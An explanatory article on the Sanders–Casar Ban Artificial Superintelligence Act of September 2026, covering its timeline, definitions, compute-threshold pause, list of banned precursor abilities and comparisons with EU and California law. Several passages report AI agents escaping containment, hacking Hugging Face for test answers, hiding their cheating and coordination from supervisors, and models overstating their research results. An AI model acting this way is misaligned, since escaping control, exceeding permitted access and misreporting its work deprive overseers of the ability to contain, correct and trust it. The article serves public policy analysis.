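# The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026

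## What is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which broadly means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. It would also halt development of the most advanced AI systems until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and safety rules in place. People who break either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would commit the US to seeking agreements with other countries to prevent anyone from building superintelligence anywhere. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would become law only if both chambers of Congress passed it and the president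 signed it, or Congress overrode a veto.

Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont who has run for president twice. Casar is a Democrat from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organized left wing of the Democrats in Congress. The bill follows several other moves on AI that Sanders made in 2026. His March bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. In June he proposed a public investment fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In August he wrote to the companies and asked them to pause AI development, as Axios reported in *Sanders calls for AI development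 pause* (2026).

### From announcement to introduction

On Thursday 3 September the two lawmakers announced the bill without publishing its full text. Sanders's office released a one-page summary and a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which described the Act as "forthcoming legislation". Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

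OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra the same day. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people. The timing suggests that the release did not prompt the bill. The first news stories on the bill appeared around midday, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) places the release that night. Sanders and Casar gave other reasons for the bill, chiefly a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control.

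Several outlets mistakenly reported on 3 September that Sanders had already introduced the bill. They included the Washington Examiner, in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, which gave the same date. An AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, contained the same error under the title *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The mistake is understandable because Sanders said "I am introducing legislation" in the press release, and two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced another AI bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, the same day. Common Dreams covered the two bills together.

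To formally introduce a bill in the Senate, the sponsor presents a text, the chamber reads it twice and a committee receives it, as the printed record of Sanders's data-center bill shows. None of this had happened to the superintelligence bill by 3 September. Irwin reported that the Senate was in recess until 14 September, and on 15 September Sanders told an audience that he would introduce the bill the following week. Every detail in the early coverage comes from a press release and a single page of bullet points.

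Sanders spent the weeks in between looking for allies. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 September that he would hold a bipartisan briefing for senators. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) gave the date as 16 September and listed the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated one of the summer's incidents. The Associated Press later confirmed that Sanders had briefed colleagues that week. On 15 September he also spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) described him sharing the stage with Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Donald Trump's White House. Both men wanted tighter control of AI companies, but Sanders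 wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a complete technological break from it. Casar told the audience that Congress was "closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections."

The text came out on Wednesday 23 September with a longer, section-by-section summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives that day as the date of introduction. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the bill as "unveiled" and notes that it did not yet have a number. Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that week, and Sanders pressed Trump to seek joint restrictions on AI with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence.

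### The September 3 summary and the bill text

Two sets of documents circulate under the same name. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out five aims. The documents of September 23 turn those aims into rules and add a number for the pause and a permit system. The right-hand column below is based on accounts of the later documents by Stan, Roll Call and the Associated Press.

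| | September 3 summary | Documents of 23 September, as the press described them |
|---|---|---|
| What the pause covers | "Advanced AI development", with no threshold | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| The regulator | A cabinet-level agency without a name, plus an expert advisory board | The Department of Artificial Intelligence, plus a board |
| When the pause ends | When the regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models | When the Department has a full staff and clear rules |
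| Permission to build or sell afterwards | No licensing scheme | A charter from the Department |
| Warning signs | "Dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands | "Superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as deceiving humans |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years | 20 years |

Both versions define superintelligence in two parts, one about how a system compares with people and the other about whether it could overpower them. The summary and press accounts of the bill use slightly different wording, and the difference affects which systems the ban would cover.

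### Three terms

*Are we close to an intelligence explosion* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that is about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains. A capable new hire in a small office can keep the accounts, answer complaints, and learn the ordering system when a colleague leaves. AGI would be software with that kind of range. A calculator is far better at sums than any bookkeeper, but it isn't AGI because it can't do anything else.

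Superintelligence lies beyond that. Scientific American, in *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, defines it as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. The chess program on a phone beats every grandmaster alive, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in engineering, law, persuasion and most other things people do by thinking. When Sanders announced the bill, he added that a superintelligence would be "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Greater ability and escape from control are separate properties, and a system might have either without the other.

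A recent change in official language adds some confusion, because the White House now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, while the bill uses it only for the systems it would ban. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. On 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", under the heading of an "era of Super Intelligence".

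Training compute, the third term, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and using arithmetic to adjust its internal numbers slightly, over and over, until its outputs improve. The bill's threshold is 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation, such as an addition, every second, they would need about 40 million years to reach it. Training compute measures the work that went into a model, and only indirectly what the model can do. It is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

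### How the parts fit together

The bill's permanent ban depends on what a system can do, so someone has to examine systems and judge their abilities. Its temporary pause uses a simpler test, the amount of compute used in training, to stop the largest projects while the government builds an agency that can judge abilities. The pause does not cover smaller systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs" from the technology.

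Suppose the bill became law while a company was developing a model that needed 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold. According to Stan, the pause would begin immediately, and the company would have to stop. The published descriptions give no date for resuming work. The company would have to wait until the Department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, and would then need a charter, the Department's permission to build or sell advanced AI systems. Roll Call reported that the rules would require the company to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before releasing the model to the public. According to Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, the regulator would also monitor such systems at every stage of their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If the model turned out to be a superintelligence, a charter would not exempt it, and the regulator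 would supervise its destruction.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether it bans systems with abilities that the sponsors treat as signs that superintelligence is near. These abilities include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying one's own functions. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems that show these precursor characteristics. Stan, working from the section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. In the documents of 3 September, the press release put systems that can subvert shutdown commands under the ban, while the one-page summary listed the same ability among those the regulator would require to be removed. Depending on the reading, a model that deceived its testers would be either illegal or in need of repair.

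The penalties apply to both the ban and the pause, and the September 3 summary extends them to attempts to violate or get around either one. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, a term that Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, the sponsors propose judicial dissolution, a court order that ends a company's existence, which they call the "corporate death penalty". A firm that expects to earn hundreds of billions from a more powerful model might treat fines alone as a cost of doing business, but dissolution would prevent it from collecting those earnings.

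Because these rules would apply only within the United States, the bill would also require the Department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere. The summary adds export controls, which limit sales of sensitive technology abroad, and coordination with allies. The domestic rules would apply even before any international agreement was reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without a matching international agreement.

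## What would count as artificial superintelligence, and do current systems qualify?

The bill, now numbered S. 5493, would ban any system that meets either of its two tests for artificial superintelligence. A system meets the performance test if it outperforms people at most mental work, and the catastrophe test if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No public evidence shows that a current model meets the catastrophe test. Whether one meets the performance test depends on which tasks count and which people it is compared with.

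According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article that quotes the bill text, the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. This rule may matter more than either test. The sponsors themselves have said that today's models can do two of the things on that list.

### How the wording changed

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September counted an AI system as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could "easily" modify it to reach that level. Their press release of the same day used a higher standard, describing systems that "surpass human intelligence", a phrase quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

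The bill text of 23 September appears to use the higher standard. Stan describes its performance test as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, uses "exceeds" in Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call uses the same word. None of the three mentions the clause on systems that someone could easily modify, but they are paraphrasing, so the bill may still contain it.

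Suppose an examiner compares a system with people on each of 100 mental tasks.

| Hypothetical system | September 3 summary | Bill text, as Stan describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people at 90 tasks and beats them at 10 | Superintelligence | Not superintelligence |
| Beats people at 60 tasks and fails at 40 | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| Beats people at 30 tasks from many fields and fails at 70 | Arguable, since 30 tasks could be a "broad range" | Not superintelligence |
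| Fails at most tasks as sold, but would beat people at 60 after cheap retraining | Superintelligence | Depends on whether the bill kept the clause on modification |

The system in the top row is roughly what most researchers mean by AGI. Dropping "match" removes it from the ban, which is the most important change between the two versions. The clause on modification also matters, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone with a copy of a model can often train the refusals away. Without the clause, a company could argue that a model that refuses to use an ability does not legally have it.

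The catastrophe test also changed from the September 3 summary, which covered systems able to bring about "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, and a system that could run an effective disinformation campaign during an election might qualify. In press accounts of the bill text, the test doesn't mention the government and covers "destruction" as well as "disempowerment". Adding "destruction" makes clear that the ban covers a system that could kill everyone without first taking power, for example by designing a pathogen.

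Because a system only has to meet one of the two tests, a program that was superhuman only at designing viruses could fail the performance test and still be illegal. An obedient system that beat people at most tasks would also be illegal, even if it was harmless. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, combines the two ideas by defining superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Under that definition, a system that beat people at law or chemistry would qualify only if its abilities made it that dangerous.

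As the press describes it, the bill's performance test does not require a system to act independently. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, does include this requirement. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a plain-language account of the bill. Sanders has said he fears machines acting beyond human control, yet a system that only answered questions could meet his bill's performance test if its answers were good enough.

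### Do current models outperform people?

The press accounts compare a system with human performance but do not specify whether that means an average adult, a working specialist or the best person in the world at a task. These standards are very different, and current models do far better against the first than against the third.

The strongest public models already outperform any one person on examinations. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines, and the best model tested answered 8% of the full set correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using software tools. A specialist might match that score in their own field but would do badly in most others. The result is fairly strong evidence of breadth but weaker evidence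 about "most domains or tasks", because exam questions have short answers that a marker can check, and much intellectual work does not.

Mathematics offers harder tasks. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that leading models now make discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, in an afternoon and for a few hundred dollars. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the manuscripts, released in October, were by a single unreleased model and solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000. An examiner could report this as failure on nine problems in ten, or as one model producing more papers in a single release than almost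 any mathematician writes in a lifetime. Keeping the model unreleased would not exempt it from the bill, since Reason reports that the prohibition on systems with precursor traits extends to internal use.

The clearest evidence of weakness comes from research that needs experiments as well as reasoning. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and that the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of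 an ability to invent.

Even this result depends on the comparison. The models were measured against specialists' successful work and fell short of it. Most adults could not have started the task, and many professional researchers would have failed at it, so a model that achieves 15% of an expert's gain still outperforms the average person.

Two competent examiners could therefore look at the same scores and disagree about whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is a superintelligence. An examiner who compared them with typical adults on desk tasks that take a few hours would probably say yes, while one who compared them with specialists on projects that take months would say no. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the law means. The choice between "domains" and "tasks" allows similar disagreement. Medicine might be treated as one domain, in which a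 model is better than most doctors at diagnosis from written notes, or as hundreds of tasks, many of which nobody has tested a model on.

The September 3 wording would have been easier to apply and stricter. It would have covered any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which very likely includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Could a current model overpower humanity?

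To meet the catastrophe test, a system must be able to both "plan" and "execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Execution is the harder requirement, since a language model or a person can write such a plan. The test applies regardless of intentions, so a system with the means would be illegal even if it had never shown hostility.

Nobody can safely run that test from start to finish, so examiners have to measure parts of it. Hacking is the part with the best recent evidence. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards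 and put no defenders on the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.

A real incident earlier in the year did not involve those artificial conditions. Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

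These are serious abilities, but they fall far short of the catastrophe test. Breaking into one company's network does not give a system control over armies, power grids or food supplies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete an assigned task. The harder problem is that this kind of evidence never gives a clear yes or no. A regulator would have to decide how many components are enough, because only an actual catastrophe would be conclusive proof.

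The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site sets limits on AI development and provides that anyone who exceeds them without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an enforcer would not have to prove what the finished system could do. Sanders and Casar instead chose to ban the abilities that might come before superintelligence.

### The precursor characteristics

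The bill bans systems that have these abilities, and the language Reason quotes from it settles the disagreement between Roll Call and Stan on this point. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Stan's term, "warning sign", fairly describes why an ability is on the list but does not convey that the bill bans systems that have it.

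Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, has a motive to read the text broadly, but its reading matches the ban that Casar highlighted. The verbs are also broader than those in the September 3 summary, which covered only developing and deploying. A person who downloaded a model with one of the listed abilities would possess it, and an investor might be funding it.

Reason and Roll Call between them appear to describe five of the six characteristics. Current models have some of these more plainly than others.

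The first capability on the list is to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. In Epoch AI's test, however, the models could not reproduce the inventive part of the work. Whether current systems qualify depends on how much of the process they must automate. No public model qualifies if the bill requires all of it, but ordinary coding assistants might if any substantial part is enough.

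The list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers, which the UK institute's results and the attack on Hugging Face both show current models can do. In their press release of 23 September, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the leading models on sale would be illegal on two grounds as soon as the bill took effect.

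Deceiving humans is a third characteristic. The agents that hid their cheating from OpenAI's staff would meet any reasonable version of it. If the bill's wording is as unqualified as Roll Call's paraphrase, a poker program that bluffs would also meet it, even though such programs are not a step toward superintelligence. A small program would not be exempt, because the threshold of 10^25 operations applies only to the pause.

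The bill uses the term "uplift" for help in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Testers generally use it to mean the extra help a person gets from an AI model beyond what books and search engines provide, and they measure it by giving people the same task with and without the model. Almost any model that knows chemistry gives a beginner a little uplift, so a ban on this capacity needs a threshold.

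The remaining example is a system that can modify its own functions. An agent that retrains its own network clearly does this. An agent that edits the instruction file it reads at the start of each session arguably does too, and useful software routinely works this way.

Reason also objects that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, only once and doesn't define it. This seems a smaller problem than the breadth of the list. Recursive self-improvement consists of automating AI research and modifying one's own functions, and the bill bans both by name. Casar also reads the bill as a ban on RSI. He posted "Ban RSI" in November, and when the podcast *Machine Gods* asked him how such a ban would work, he pointed to this bill.

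There is a good argument for banning precursors. If the only proof that a system could overpower humanity is that it does so, a law that waits for proof is useless, and testers can already measure hacking and deception. But in practice the list of precursors, rather than the definition of superintelligence, would determine which systems are illegal. Congress could spend months deciding whether superintelligence means equaling people or exceeding them, and the decision would make no practical difference to a model that was already illegal because it could hack. The list is also hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI, and with the regulator's task of supervising the removal of dangerous abilities. If possessing a system with such an ability is a crime, a company can hardly remove the ability unless the bill makes an exception for that work.

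### Does the definition confuse AGI with superintelligence?

Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, a column published a week before Sanders and Casar announced the bill, describes the defining feature of AGI as the ability to generalize between domains and perform at human level across a broad range of capabilities. The September 3 summary uses almost the same words for superintelligence. On that wording, the objection that the sponsors would have banned AGI under another name is correct. If Brockman was right about GPT-6 Astra, that wording would also have covered a model already on the market.

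The bill text partly meets the objection by requiring a system to exceed human performance, but its threshold is still lower than the one in Scientific American's definition, which uses the best humans as the standard. Under the bill as Stan describes it, a system slightly better than an ordinary adult at 51 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example would be a superintelligence, though few researchers would call it that.

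Courts could not easily use the term's ordinary meaning to fill the gap, because usage is inconsistent. Hammond applies "Super Intelligence" to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions", and keeps "true Super Intelligence" for something further off. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, titles its page on AI research and standards *Super intelligence*. The word can refer to anything from a standards program to a machine that could end civilization, so the bill's scope depends entirely on its own definition.

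A supporter could defend the low threshold as a deliberate margin of safety. The owner of software that equals a person can run thousands of copies at once, so its abilities soon exceed one person's, as the attack on Hugging Face partly illustrated. If AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence, a ban that begins only at superintelligence may begin too late. This is a respectable argument for banning AGI, but Sanders and Casar have presented their bill as a ban on superintelligence, and voters and legislators who support it on that basis might not support the stricter ban.

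Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has a more general reply to complaints about the definition, which is that laws often regulate categories whose limits need expert judgment. American drug law is an example. Under a 1986 federal statute, prosecutors can treat a new chemical as an illegal drug if it is "substantially similar" to a banned one and the seller intends people to consume it. There is no formula for substantial similarity, so courts decide after hearing testimony from chemists.

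The reply works well against the complaint that superintelligence has no sharp boundary, since most important legal categories lack one, although vagueness matters more when a mistake can send someone to prison. It works less well for the rest of the definition. Chemists in a drug case can compare the new substance with a specific banned one, but AI experts have no existing superintelligence to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra. Expert judgment also cannot correct a definition that Congress has written to cover the wrong systems. If experts agreed that a model hacks computers and deceives its testers, the precursor rule would make it illegal even if they all thought it was nowhere near superintelligence.

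## Which AI systems would the pause stop?

The pause would stop development of AI systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations. That figure comes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported in Stan's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026). The threshold is lower than Cappelletti's description of the systems as "the most advanced" suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it in March 2023, and so have many models that their developers have since replaced.

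Nearly all other AI software falls far below the threshold, so Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI is correct about the pause. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example of the medical research he hopes to protect. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly 3,000 times less than the threshold. But the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are above the threshold, and some of the hoped-for breakthroughs may come from their successors.

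### The arithmetic

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers. One is the model's count of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The other is the amount of training text, measured in tokens, which are chunks of about three-quarters of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The usual estimate is therefore:

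training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes, barely |
| 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | No |

The top row is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. The third row shows that a developer can exceed the limit by training on more text, without building a bigger model. A developer who wanted to stay legal could stop at 23 trillion tokens and lose very little.

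Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

An inspector could check a developer's figure against its hardware. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would perform 10^25 operations in about a month. Few organizations own that many chips, and a data center that houses them is hard to hide.

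### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025). Developers announced about two a month during 2024. If that pace merely held, the total would pass 60 by the end of 2026. The developers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in the US, Mistral in France, and several Chinese companies. The counts are partly guesswork because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data, so Epoch AI has to infer the compute from hardware, spending or test scores.

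The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will keep growing as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that a moving threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year. Sanders and Casar chose a fixed threshold, which is simpler for developers to plan around but will gradually cover ordinary commercial models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs had already passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025.

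### What the pause would forbid

The pause would clearly stop a new training run above the threshold. Whether it would stop other work depends on what counts as "development" and how the bill adds up operations. The accounts by Stan, Cappelletti and Roll Call do not cover either point.

The pause would probably forbid further training of a model that is already above the compute threshold. Stan describes the covered systems as those "trained on 10^25 or more operations", which most naturally means the total over a system's life. If each training run counted separately, a company could improve its best model indefinitely through runs of 9 × 10^24 operations each, and the pause would accomplish little.

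Counting the total creates a problem with fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model in the table on 100 million tokens of its own records. This takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/150,000 of the original training. The hospital could do this on rented computers in an afternoon, but it would be training a system whose total exceeds 10^25 operations.

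Other lawmakers have dealt with this by considering how much someone changes the model. S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, treats anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, according to the text on Congress.wiki. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The hospital would not count as a provider under the European rule, and very likely would not count as a developer under the Senate bill. Without a similar rule, the Sanders–Casar pause could reach thousands of small users who add no danger beyond what the original model already posed.

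Models already on sale could apparently stay on sale. All three accounts describe a halt to development, and none mentions a recall. In Cappelletti's account, the requirement for federal approval before deployment seems to begin only after the pause, so the status of a finished but unreleased model is unclear. If the pause covers only development, a company could release such a model on the day the bill took effect, before a Department existed to approve or refuse it. The separate ban on systems with precursor characteristics could still remove models that the pause does not cover.

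The pause would not affect most university researchers, because they cannot afford to reach the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that a training run at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars. A laboratory that trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the limit. But academics who study large models by retraining them are in the same position as the hospital, and some of that work is safety research, such as testing whether a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but the published descriptions of the Sanders–Casar bill mention no such exemption.

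A rule based on compute would treat open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same as closed ones. Meta could not train a larger successor to Llama 3.1 405B during the pause, but people who already had copies of Llama could presumably keep running them. Retraining those copies raises the fine-tuning problem again and would be difficult to police, since people can do it on rented machines anywhere. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold, so an American company could legally keep developing it until its total training compute reached 10^25 operations.

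### The same number in other laws

The EU's 2024 AI Act also sets a threshold at 10^25 operations. Above that number, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that pose a "systemic risk". The provider does not have to stop training, but it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can also argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite the compute.

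California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers that break these rules can be fined up to $1 million.

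| Measure | Threshold | Duty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 or more | Stop development until the pause ends, then obtain a charter |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | More than 10^26 | Submit to federal evaluation before deployment |

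The definition of S. 2938's scope given here is from Congress Docket's summary of the bill. According to that summary, the secretary of energy could propose a different definition, subject to Congress's approval. The European Commission can also update its threshold. Accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill do not describe a way to change its threshold without a new act of Congress.

Sanders and Casar have therefore combined the lowest threshold in the table with the most severe consequences. European regulators can tolerate catching a few harmless models, since the provider only has to do some testing and paperwork. Under the pause, the same mistake would stop a project, and anyone who continued it could go to prison. Supporters can reply that the pause is temporary, and that a low threshold is the cautious choice while nobody has rules for telling harmless models from dangerous ones.

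The laws also differ in what computing they count. SB 53 includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes the computing used to generate artificial training data. In *RTFB*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz examined an earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that counted only the "final training run". The bill's first threshold, 10^24 operations, separated "low-concern" systems from "medium-concern" ones. If only the final run counts, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, use that model to write training material for a smaller one, and report only the smaller model's compute.

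### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Lawmakers use compute because a developer can estimate it in advance, when nobody can yet measure how dangerous the model will be. California's legislators faced this problem with SB 1047, a 2024 bill. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* describes it as an attempt to address concerns about the largest and most powerful AI systems. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, the bill was meant to regulate only models that could cause massive harm, but targeting those models precisely was difficult. The drafters combined a compute threshold with an exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe, and legislators later removed the exemption.

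A capability test can't be run until training has produced a model, and by then the model may already be able to hack its way out of the developer's computers, or a thief may already have copied it. More compute also generally produces a more capable model when the training method stays the same. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make these arguments for a compute threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and add that outsiders can verify compute and that a threshold spares small developers. They recommend using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and advise against using compute alone to decide what a developer must do. The EU's law follows that advice fairly closely, and the charter system that would replace the pause might too, but the pause itself does not.

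The most serious weakness is that training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, developers could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 operations after about 27 months. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, but outperformed it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report.

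This matters more for a pause than for a reporting rule, because the longer the pause lasts, the more capable the models just under the threshold become, while larger projects remain stopped. The pause might slow this progress, because researchers discover some efficient methods through large experiments, but it would also give every company a strong reason to look for more of them.

Small models can also learn from large ones. DeepSeek took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was under the threshold, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions from its much larger R1 model. In DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, the resulting model answered 70% of the questions on a demanding high-school mathematics exam correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates is over the threshold, answered 9% correctly. A regulator going by training compute would therefore have stopped the model that scored lower,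 though one exam is a narrow comparison and GPT-4o was not built for long mathematical reasoning.

Another gap is the computation a model uses after training. A model can solve harder problems if its owner lets it reason for longer or make many attempts. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it reported a score of 74% on the same exam with one attempt per question, and 93% when software chose the best of 1,000 attempts. The model's training compute was the same in both cases. A company under the pause could keep its existing model unchanged and spend its money on running it for longer or running thousands of copies together.

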